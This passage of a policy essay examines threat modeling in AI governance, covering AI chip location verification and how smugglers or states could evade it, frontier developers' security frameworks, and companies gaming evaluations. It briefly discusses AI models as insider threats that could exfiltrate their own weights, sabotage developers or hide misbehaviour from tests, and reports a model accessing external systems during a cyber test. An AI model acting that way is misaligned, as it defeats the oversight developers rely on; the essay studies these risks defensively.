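A slow reply could come from a chip in China or from one in Singapore behind a congested network. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the area, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, but it is still hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is within about 150 km of China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1 ms to rule out a chip in China, which leaves the chip almost no time to calculate its signature.

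The method is much less precise than GPS, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it as harder to fake. It is also fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

### A smuggler and a state

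Requiring a timed, signed reply would have defeated the trick alleged in the Super Micro case, since a non-working replica has no key to sign with. The real servers in China couldn't have replied to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms either. A commercial smuggler could most easily evade this check by keeping the chips offline.

A chip's failure to reply can expose a smuggler only if someone keeps a register of chips and their intended locations, notices which ones have stopped replying, and sends an investigator. Chips also fail to reply for innocent reasons, such as repairs or network faults. If a million chips were abroad and 1% of them failed to reply for these reasons in a given month, investigators would have 10,000 leads to sort through. The method also can't track a chip in a crate or a warehouse. American authorities have partly filled that gap by hiding tracking devices in shipments,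 according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then use the key to answer for a chip in China, and the timing would show the location of the key rather than the chip. Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small quirks of its hardware instead, and their method recognized up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. A state could also take over a landmark server and falsify the measurements.

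A smuggler with a $47 million profit to protect might not bother to extract keys from thousands of chips, but a government that badly wanted the chips might. Location checks therefore look fairly strong against the smugglers in the court cases and much weaker against the government that the export controls ultimately target. They could still help against that government if it gets most of its chips from smugglers.

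*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that timed replies would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. The researchers would still use inspections to follow up leads.

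Avellar and Grunewald suggest another option that needs no new chip software. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had diverted half of its chips, a request for five would reveal at least one missing chip about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If it had diverted only a tenth, the chance would be about 41%. Staff would still have to confirm that each chip was genuine, because serial-number stickers can be copied.

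### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of December 4, the act was not yet law.

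Nvidia's best-known objection is the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text expressly does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. This is a good answer on kill switches but a less complete one on security, because software that responds to outside messages can have flaws whatever the law intends, and somebody would have to test it.

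The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

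Nvidia's products make it harder to claim that verification is infeasible. Nvidia first offered its Fleet Intelligence software as an option. Around the start of December 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the software as a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. A news report on an earlier version, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, described a method that times replies to servers run by Nvidia. Under that arrangement, Nvidia checks its own customers and may lose sales if it finds a problem. CSET recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers instead.

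Critics argue more convincingly that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Its replies to a location check would be equally fast in both cases. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that BIS issued a rule against this workaround in November 2026. To enforce it, officials will need to know who a cloud company's customers are, which they can't learn from a timed reply.

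The bill, as drafted, also doesn't require timed replies. Exporters could use inspections or company attestations instead. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic certifications from an American-headquartered company only if the Commerce Secretary determined that the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips. If officials apply that condition loosely, exporters could comply by making another declaration, even though the law is meant to address false ones.

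## Do AI policy writers lack this skill?

The legislators behind the Chip Security Act were worried about smugglers who lie, but their bill could let exporters certify their own compliance. Perhaps nobody asked how an exporter would cheat, or perhaps somebody did and accepted the weakness to win industry's support. The bill would read the same either way, which makes it hard to test whether policy writers lack skill in threat modeling.

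The thesis is that many AI policy writers don't think about opponents, and that this gap is more common than any other. Laws and company policies offer some evidence on the first claim, but almost none on the second.

### Which attackers do the texts name?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they meet their legal duties in the European Union. Each signatory to its safety and security chapter must set a "Security Goal" that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against." These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The company must explain to the EU's AI Office how its defenses meet the goal.

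This comes close to making a threat model compulsory. The Code treats AI models as possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its developer's work. The required list omits states, but a company that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack would have to include it. Signing is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

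American texts are vaguer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties." That phrase covers everyone, so it doesn't identify which attackers developers should plan for. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that legislators passed in June 2025, mentioned sophisticated actors but didn't define them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

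The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on a June executive order, warns of "exploitation and cyberattacks by adversaries" and promises technology to "defeat any and all threats." This language is normal for a fact sheet, but an engineer couldn't design anything from it, because a threat model also has to list the attacks the defender won't try to stop.

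The developers' own policies go into more detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares 12 company frameworks and lists the security of model weights among their shared components. Three of the largest developers updated their frameworks in 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The table compares the possible thieves of model weights named in each framework.

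| Text | Attackers named | Left out or left open |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Non-state outsiders, insiders (including AI models), others the company expects | States, unless the company expects them |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Who they are and what they can do |
| Anthropic | A different set for each level of AI capability, from opportunistic thieves to groups backed by leading states | In the security standard it adopted in 2025: sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state |
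| Google | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for models that people could misuse | A defense against states, for those same models |
| Meta | "Internal and external threat actors" | Any level of capability |

OpenAI is harder to classify. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the appendix on security consists mostly of principles and themes, such as "Comprehensive Security Threat Models." OpenAI promises threat models but has not yet told the public which adversaries they include.

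### Are the exclusions reasonable?

Excluding an attacker may be good threat modeling if the company gives a sound reason. Google gives a reason for each kind of misuse. It recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google argues that the people who would benefit most have low to medium resources and "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of OC3. For models that could help with cyberattacks, it accepts that states might want to steal them, but it expects defenders to automate and society to adapt. It therefore thinks the benefits of stronger security are unlikely to justify the harm to innovation.

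The argument about weapons assumes that whoever steals the weights also makes the weapon. But an intelligence service could steal the weights and then lose control of them, or a syndicate could sell them to a small group that has never hacked anything. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, and Level 2+ should offer some protection against syndicates, so the remaining gap mostly concerns states. A state might have little reason to pass on a stolen model, but that is a further assumption about motive and should be stated explicitly.

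Google also lets itself use weaker security than it recommends if its protections match or exceed those other developers apply to similar models. This is sensible for a single company, because securing one model does little good if thieves can easily steal an equivalent one elsewhere. But if every company followed this rule, they could all lower their security to the level of the least secure developer.

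In May 2025, Anthropic was introducing a security standard called ASL-3, which it said was meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Just as it did so, it removed some attackers from the standard's scope. The previous version of its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

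Anthropic gives two main reasons for excluding insiders. First, it was worried that large numbers of people would get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons, and it considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. That is a good argument, since attackers tend to take the easiest route. The second reason, that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model and so they don't much affect the overall risk, is weaker. A single employee could make the weights available to everyone by publishing them, and the experts whom RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a significant risk. How much the exclusion matters also depends on who counts as an insider. If the term covers staff at the companies that host the model, the exclusion applies to people whom Anthropic neither hires nor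 supervises.

The 2026 policy assumes a much more hostile environment. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights even from teams backed by leading states, and restrict what insiders can do, "up to and including the company's CEO." Few policies treat the head of their own company as a threat. However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Google similarly says that SL4, which it recommends for models that can fully automate its AI research, "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole." Both companies can describe the strongest attackers well, but neither promises to stop them.

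Even Anthropic's recommendations assume compliance, in the claim that developers wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. The reasoning seems to be that a rival who stole a model would still have to apply the required safeguards, so the theft wouldn't cause a catastrophe. But a company willing to steal from a competitor has already shown that it will break rules when it has enough to gain. The assumption holds only if the regime is credible, which here has to mean that somebody would notice if a stolen model were running without safeguards.

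Meta's framework covers misuse carefully but theft only briefly. Its threat scenarios include state and non-state actors and distinguish low-skilled from high-skilled ones. Meta tests its safeguards against "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose access depends on how it releases the model. Someone who can only send the model questions can try jailbreaks, while someone who can download the weights can retrain it. But Meta promises only baseline controls to protect the weights. At the highest risk level, it promises to prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable."

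Naming an attacker doesn't guarantee a demanding test, either. Meta says that a model above its moderate risk level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of biology questions that could help with weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. A model could therefore pass even if up to 60% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on the same question are not independent, one unsafe answer is a long way from a weapon, and Meta may raise the threshold for riskier models. But a determined attacker will keep trying, so an average refusal rate is a better measure of safety in ordinary use than against such an attacker.

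### What if the company itself cheats?

Developers want to stop all of these attackers, whether people or models. A policy writer also has to consider the developer as a possible opponent. The texts contain more safeguards against developers than a reader would find by searching for the word "adversary."

Under the EU Code, companies must normally have independent outsiders evaluate their models. They may not retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces the incentive to hide problems.

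But some of the checks rely on the company being checked. For each relevant evaluation, the company gives the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which should show whether the summary scores make sense. Because the company draws the samples, a dishonest one could pick the five most reassuring results and call them random. The Office can ask for more, but the company draws those too. A safer rule would require the company to number all its results and submit a sealed record of them, and then let the Office choose which ones to inspect.

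The requirement for outside evaluators has a similar weakness. A company may go without them if it searches early and fails to appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that preferred not to be evaluated could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would still have to justify the absence to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty, but it would run the search itself and decide how much uncertainty to allow for.

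California relies more on punishment. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company expected to gain $50 million from a false statement that went undetected, and to lose only a single maximum fine if caught, it would break even at a 98% chance of detection (50 / 51). Multiple violations, lost customers and angry investors could raise the real cost. The drafters clearly considered that a company might lie, but they may not have compared the penalty with what the company could gain. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praises it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures, but that flexibility also makes it harder to define a broken promise.

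Some parts of Anthropic's own policy also guard against cheating by the company. Outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for income. Staff can report violations anonymously and can take complaints about the executive in charge of the policy to a board member. But an outside review is mandatory only when a model passes a certain capability threshold and the public report is also heavily redacted, and Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request a review in other cases.

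A July 2026 change at Anthropic shows how two threat models can conflict. The company used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Having fewer readers reduces the number of people who could leak secrets or sell them to a spy, but also the number who could notice that the public version is misleading. Policy writers will approve of the change if they think only about theft and object to it if they think only about corporate dishonesty.

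The AI model is a third kind of opponent, and companies are still working out how to write about it. AI Lab Watch criticizes OpenAI for relying on behavioral tests, because a model trying to subvert its safeguards could misbehave too rarely to be seen doing so during testing. Such a model is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, except that it comes from the company's own laboratory. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test, and is preparing another version of its framework. OpenAI (2026) had already published a separate document in May on how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

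### What a text reveals about its author

The EU Code and two of the company frameworks describe attackers in some detail, and even the vaguer laws provide for whistleblowers or penalties. On this evidence, AI policy texts don't generally ignore attackers. But the texts are a poor guide to their writers' skill at threat modeling, for several reasons.

Legislators may leave the attacker undefined on purpose. California's law covers companies with different products and different likely attackers, and a definition written in 2025 could soon be out of date. A drafter who knows this might well choose "internal or external parties" and expect each company to fill in the details. Some details may also be secret, as they are for nuclear plants. And legislators who need votes sometimes accept a clause they know is weak.

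It is just as easy to overestimate a writer's skill, since someone can copy "SL3" into a bill without understanding what it assumes about the attacker. The company frameworks may make policy teams look more skilled than they are, because large developers employ security engineers who can write or correct the security sections. A fairer sample would be ordinary documents from think tanks, ministries and legislative offices, whose writers often have no such colleague.

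Research on verification provides the strongest counterexamples. RAND, Baker and colleagues, Ansari, and Avellar and Grunewald all do AI policy research and plan for opponents who steal or cheat. But people who choose to study verification are already interested in cheating, so their work is weak evidence that someone drafting a rule on transparency or licensing has the same skill.

The closest thing to a count is Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for international agreements. The proposals cover cheating, but mostly the kind that happens where an inspector is already looking. If this pattern is common, policy writers do think about adversaries but may stop after the first one, which is probably easier to correct than not thinking about adversaries at all.

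### What people in the field report

Ansari remarks that the governance and engineering literatures on AI hardware rarely connect. That fits the claim that policy writers lack threat-modeling skill, since a policy writer who never reads engineers will miss the attacks that engineers know about. But it fits other explanations equally well, such as a general lack of knowledge about hardware, because the same writer will also miss what the hardware can do, what it costs and how long it takes to build.

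*AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study CSET published in November 2025, examined five American governance proposals to identify the assumptions each one needs in order to succeed. The proposals came from industry, academia, civil society, and state and federal government. This kind of analysis is close to threat modeling, because it could reveal assumptions such as "companies will report truthfully." It is also broader, because it can reveal assumptions that may be wrong even if everybody is honest, such as that enough qualified auditors exist or that a test measures what its designers intended. The five proposals were used to demonstrate a method for policymakers, and they are too few to show how often any one assumption is wrong.

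Volunteers have also red-teamed *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the advocacy group ControlAI that includes an international treaty. Red-teaming means attacking something on purpose to find its weaknesses, and this exercise shows the skill being used outside government and industry. It is limited evidence of a shortage, though, because people who set out to find flaws in a long proposal will nearly always find some, even in one written by security engineers.

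In interviews about talent needs, such as those on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, people in AI governance say which staff and skills the field is short of. These interviews can miss a scarce skill, because employers notice the shortages that delay their current projects, and an organization in which nobody thinks about cheating may not realize that anything is missing. They can also exaggerate a shortage, because a manager who has just read about a theft may ask for security people even if the office needs other staff more. The older interviews also come from a time when there were few AI laws to evade.

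### Would another skill have helped more?

Policy writers may need cryptography, hardware knowledge or operational experience more than they need threat modeling. One way to compare these skills is to take known weaknesses and ask what someone would have needed to know to spot each one in advance.

| Weakness | The question to ask | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors allegedly checked stickers on replica servers | Who controls the evidence? | Operational experience of inspections |
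| A power meter can miss hidden computation | Could the operator do the declared work with less energy? | Measurements on real chips |
| Another computer could answer for a smuggled chip | Who else could hold the key? | Cryptography and hardware security |
| Health care organizations assessed their own compliance | What happens if nobody checks? | Knowledge of the agency's staff and budget |

The questions in the middle column are all versions of "how would someone get around this?" Asking them requires no technical training, but the answers come from four different fields. For example, Kimpson and colleagues had to measure a real chip to learn how much computation a power meter could miss. A lawyer with an excellent security mindset would never have guessed that figure, but could have asked for it before drafting a treaty that relied on the meter.

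This suggests that adversarial thinking is valuable because it helps a policy writer decide which expert to call, though it doesn't replace the expert. A writer who asks the right question but can't judge the answer may also do harm, for example by rejecting every monitoring method that a state could defeat, including those that would catch most companies. Asking how people might cheat also wouldn't prevent some failures. The American rules for chemical facilities lapsed, for example, and a drafter would have needed political judgment to prevent that.

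Technical experts don't automatically have the skill either. The engineers who designed the performance counters in AI chips didn't plan for an owner who would tamper with them, and even some of the security specialists Baker and colleagues interviewed found the opponent in a verification agreement unfamiliar. A cryptographer would help a policy office with keys and signatures but might still assume that the chip's manufacturer is honest.

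### Has anyone measured it?

Nobody appears to have measured which skill AI policy writers most often lack. The evidence consists of examples, opinions and a few small comparisons, none of which rank adversarial thinking against other skills. The claim that adversarial thinking is the most common gap could be right, but it is currently a guess.

Researchers could measure this reasonably well without much difficulty by having two reviewers independently score a random sample of, say, 100 AI policy proposals. The reviewers would check whether each proposal considers how the regulated party might cheat, gets the technology right, estimates the cost, and identifies an agency able to enforce the rule. If 60 proposals ignored cheating and 75 named no capable agency, ignoring cheating would be a widespread gap but not the most common one.

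The reviewers would need to agree in advance on what counts as threat modeling. A proposal that mentions "bad actors" in passing should score lower than one that specifies who might falsify which record. The reviewers would also have to exclude proposals for which cheating hardly matters, such as a plan to fund university research, because counting them would exaggerate the gap. Authors may know more than they write, so it would also help to interview some of them and ask why they left out adversaries.

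A rare skill gap can also matter more than a common one. A wrong cost estimate may delay a program by a year, but an overlooked way to cheat may make the program useless. A policy office deciding what to teach its staff would want to know how many people have each gap, how much damage it does, and what it would cost to close through training.

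## Can people without engineering training learn to think this way?

A policy office that wants someone to anticipate cheating can train its own staff or hire security specialists and teach them policy. The better choice depends partly on whether adversarial thinking is a skill most people can learn or a trait only some have. Security experts have argued about this for years, mostly without testing it.

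### Trait or skill?

The argument usually starts with a story from Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008). He and a friend opened an ant farm and found a card in place of the ants. The buyer filled in an address, and the company mailed the ants there. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

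Schneier thinks that good security professionals can't help seeing the world this way, but that it doesn't come naturally to most people, including engineers. He has often wondered how much of the mindset is innate, and he guesses that it is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. He offers no data for this, and in the same essay he praises a university course that tries to teach the mindset. He also says anyone can practice by looking at things from an attacker's perspective, and one of his practice questions applies directly to policy writing: "Could I follow the letter of this law but get around the spirit?"

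Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, quote another security expert, Fred Schneider, who raises the doubt more bluntly by asking whether anyone can teach adversarial thinking for cybersecurity at all. He compares it to game theory, except that a game specifies every move a player can make, while in security much of the work is finding out what the moves are. If he is right, memorizing a list of known attacks won't be enough.

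Several readers of Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, agreed but added that engineers mostly plan for unintelligent failures, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, while security people plan for an opponent who chooses the failure. Similarly, a policy official who allows for late and confused reports has planned for failure, but not for a false report written to pass the checks.

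Other professions claim that they already teach the mindset. *The “Security Mindset” and “Thinking Like a Lawyer”* (2008), a blog post by someone who teaches it to law students, argues that good lawyers already have it because they learn "again and again how things broke." *Security is Mathematics* replies to Schneier that universities have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* makes a case for foreign-language lessons. These writers could all be right, but they argue from experience or theory, and teachers can easily see valuable habits of mind in their own subjects.

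There is a little data on people who work in the field. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, a paper on selecting military cyber staff, describes a study in which cybersecurity personnel were more suspicious than other military personnel, and more so the longer they had served. The job may teach suspicion, or trusting people may leave it. Another study compared test results for 139 cybersecurity workers with their superiors' ratings. Learning orientation had the highest reported correlation with the ratings, at 0.32, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings. That result may not carry over to lawyers, because everyone in the sample already worked in security and most of them may have known enough for the differences not to matter.

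### What 21 professionals described

*The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. It concludes that the mindset has three connected aspects: monitoring for things that look wrong, investigating them to find out whether there is a real flaw, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in a larger context.

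An example from Schneier's essay shows how monitoring, investigating and evaluating differ. A student collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. Monitoring means noticing that this was too easy, when most customers would just be pleased. Investigating means working out how a thief could learn a customer's name and drive away with the car. Evaluating means asking whether the dealership should care, which depends on its liability and insurance. A lawyer with no technical training might never notice the problem but still evaluate it better than a security engineer.

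According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, the three aspects develop in different ways. If so, there may be no single answer to whether this way of thinking is a trait or a skill, and a course that improves one aspect could leave the others unchanged.

The interviewees mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also said it strained their mental health, caused tension at work and damaged personal relationships. A reader of Schneier's essay similarly complained that people who don't think this way sometimes respond to a security analysis with "only a criminal would think like that" instead of objecting to the poor security. A policy office should expect some of this. Asking how a friendly company or an allied government would cheat may seem insulting, and it will probably help if a manager has explicitly given the person asking that job.

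The study was a reasonable way to find out what people mean by the term, but it provides little evidence about who could learn the mindset. The researchers interviewed 21 people, all of whom worked in cybersecurity and already believed they had the mindset. They interviewed nobody who lacked it, so they can't show that it is rare or that it makes people better at security work. Memories of how it developed are also weak evidence about teaching, since someone who says "I always thought like this" may have forgotten a parent or a boss who encouraged it.

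*Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* finds similar habits of questioning assumptions and thinking adversarially among software developers on two question-and-answer forums. This suggests the mindset extends beyond people who identify strongly with it, though developers who choose to discuss phishing are not a random sample either.

### One mindset or several?

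Arne Padmos argued in 2018 that the security field had adopted, without much evidence, the idea that a single attitude lets people think like an attacker. Padmos proposed replacing it with several attitudes, each linked to a security role in the development of a system.

Schoenmakers and colleagues later gave a different account, in which the parts belong together in one person's way of thinking. An office that believes in a single mindset will try to hire one unusual person, while an office that follows Padmos will divide the work and train each person for a part of it.

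Some experience from software supports dividing the work. Emmett Shear, a programmer who handled both development and security at his own company, commented on Schneier's essay that he couldn't do both on the same day. A commenter on the law post, who had worked on security products in the 1990s, said that quality-assurance testers, whose normal job was to make products fail, were the best at breaking into them. GreaterWrong's *security mindset*, a topic page on a site that mirrors LessWrong, separates finding holes from building an argument that a system is secure. The argument should rest on as few assumptions as possible, all of them very certain. Someone who is good at finding loopholes in a bill may therefore be bad at showing that the amended bill works.

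These anecdotes and opinions are weak evidence for a single mindset, and they aren't strong evidence for several either. But Padmos's proposal would be easier for a policy office to adopt, because nobody would have to develop a completely different personality.

Young and Krishnamurthi also dislike defining adversarial thinking as "thinking like a hacker," because this leaves "hacker" unexplained and treats hackers as a fixed type of person. They prefer to start from curriculum guidelines that define adversarial thinking as a thinking process, which anyone can do at one moment and not the next. They then broaden the definition to include any outcome the system's builder didn't intend, whether or not an opponent wants it. The broader definition affects how to read their results.

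### What beginners could do

Young and Krishnamurthi studied an accelerated introductory computing course at Brown University in fall 2020. It began with 122 students and ended with 114. About two-thirds were in their first year. Most had taken some computing at school, but they had little or no security education.

Most programming assignments came with a reading or video and a short written question. The researchers analyzed seven of these tasks. In one, students tried to trick a plagiarism detector without changing the meaning of a text. In another, they looked for hidden ways to abuse the course's discussion forum. Answers were limited to three paragraphs. The students' only instruction in this kind of thinking was one class discussion of the first two readings and typically about 50 words of written feedback per task.

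The researchers sampled 20 to 25 answers to each task, which covered 105 different students. They checked each answer for four things:

- **Experimenting:** the student tried something out and reflected on the result. Merely reporting what happened didn't count.
- **Implementation:** the student speculated about how the software worked inside. The guess could be wrong.
- **Understanding:** the student considered another person's goals or experiences, identified a social, political or economic assumption, or found a concrete unintended use. Any one of these was enough.
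- **Reference:** the student drew on material from an earlier assignment.

The two researchers applied the final rubric very consistently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Answers | Experimenting | Implementation | Understanding | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick a plagiarism detector | 25 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
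| Explain how combining many people's opinions can go wrong | 25 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Test how websites handle unusual names | 25 | 11 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Find similar YouTube searches with very different results | 24 | 11 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Show how a system's design favors some users | 20 | 0 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Find ways to abuse the discussion forum | 24 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Name human qualities that user profiles mishandle | 20 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 2 |

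Across all seven tasks, 114 of the 163 answers (70%) showed understanding. In the forum task, which is the closest to threat modeling, 23 of 24 did. One student noticed that the forum marked staff with a yellow star, so anyone could pass for staff by adding a star emoji to their last name. Another observed that the forum's designers seemed to expect abuse only from students, not from the people in charge. A policy writer who asked whether the design of an inspection agency makes the same kind of assumption would be doing well.

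Young and Krishnamurthi conclude that students can think adversarially about a system before they know how to build it. Many of the systems their students analyzed, such as a search engine, were far beyond their ability to build.

The other results were weaker. Only 26% of the answers showed experimenting, and 23% speculated about implementation. In the task on design that favors some users, students could have created an account as somebody else and looked around, but none of the sampled groups earned credit for experimenting. Only six of the 163 answers referred to earlier material. Young and Krishnamurthi take this as a possible sign that students weren't carrying over what they had learned, but they had also told the students to be brief, so some may have used earlier lessons without mentioning them. Answer quality fell on the last task, and students reported that the work had become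 repetitive.

The 70% probably overstates how many students could think like an opponent. A student could earn the understanding mark by pointing out that apps put buttons where right-handed people can reach them, even though this example involves no opponent. The researchers tried to score the parts of this category separately but couldn't do it reliably.

The study had no control group and no test before the course, so it can't show whether the students learned the skill in the course or already had it. The researchers were the course's professor and a teaching assistant, and they acknowledge that this may have inclined them to see good work. Because of the pandemic, many students were taking one course instead of four and had more time for it than usual.

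This evidence has two further limits for policy staff. The students were studying computing at a highly selective university, and a 45-year-old ministry lawyer might do better or worse. More importantly, every task told the students where to look. Finding an abuse when asked shows that someone can investigate, but not that they would have noticed the problem unprompted, which Schneier considers the important part. People drafting a reporting rule get no such prompt unless somebody supplies one. An office could do so by requiring staff to answer "Who gains by cheating on this?" for every draft, which would be much easier than changing how they think.

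### Which parts need an engineer?

The students mostly wrote about social issues, even in a computing course. The star emoji trick requires knowing that people trust a badge, but not how the forum stores names. Much of a threat model for a policy likewise depends on understanding how people behave rather than how software works.

Analyzing motive and incentives takes the least engineering knowledge. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *G* is the gain from cheating, and *L* is the loss if caught. A lawyer can find much of *L* by reading the penalties in the statute, and an economist can estimate *G*. Engineers have to establish what an instrument can detect, but *p* also depends on how many inspectors the agency has and whether they are free to follow up on what they find, which a political scientist may be better placed to judge.

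People without engineering training can also find institutional loopholes. Anyone who reads the EU's Code of Practice carefully can see that a company runs its own search for outside evaluators and may go without them if the search fails. Lawyers who write contracts routinely ask how the other side could comply on paper and still not deliver. The Brown students rarely raised legal issues, so lawyers may start with an advantage over them here.

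Political scientists and sociologists have a different advantage, since many already know how to conduct an interview. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 security researchers who study how people define and deal with threats in their social and cultural setting. Part of these researchers' work is getting people to describe the threats they face.

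People without engineering training can only partly assess who has access to a model's weights. They can use an organization chart to see who is supposed to be able to copy the weights, but an engineer has to check who actually can, since there may be a forgotten backup or a password that six people share.

Non-engineers most need help judging whether an attack is feasible and what it would cost. Most people can imagine a spy reading secrets from a computer's radio signals, but few can say whether it would work, and even the experts RAND consulted differed widely on such attacks. Without advice, a policy writer could dismiss a real attack as fiction or spend half the budget defending against one that rarely succeeds. Cost also affects the non-technical parts of a threat model, because a criminal has little motive to attempt an attack that costs more than the secret is worth.

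A legal background can mislead too. The law post says that studying failures helps lawyers build things that won't break, "or at least won't break in old ways," but new technology breaks in new ways. Lawyers are also used to opponents who have to answer to a court, which a foreign intelligence service doesn't.

Nobody appears to have given lawyers or political scientists the Brown tasks, so the idea that they have a head start is a plausible guess. A researcher could test it at little expense by giving the same draft rule to 30 lawyers and 30 security engineers, asking each for three ways to cheat, and having a mixed panel judge which ones would work.

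## Which teaching methods have been tried, and how well did they work?

Security experts often tell beginners to "think like an attacker." Adam Shostack, who devised the four-question framework, has argued against this advice for years. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), he objected that most people don't know what matters to attackers, how they spend their days or how they approach a problem. He compared the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef when they don't know how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour.

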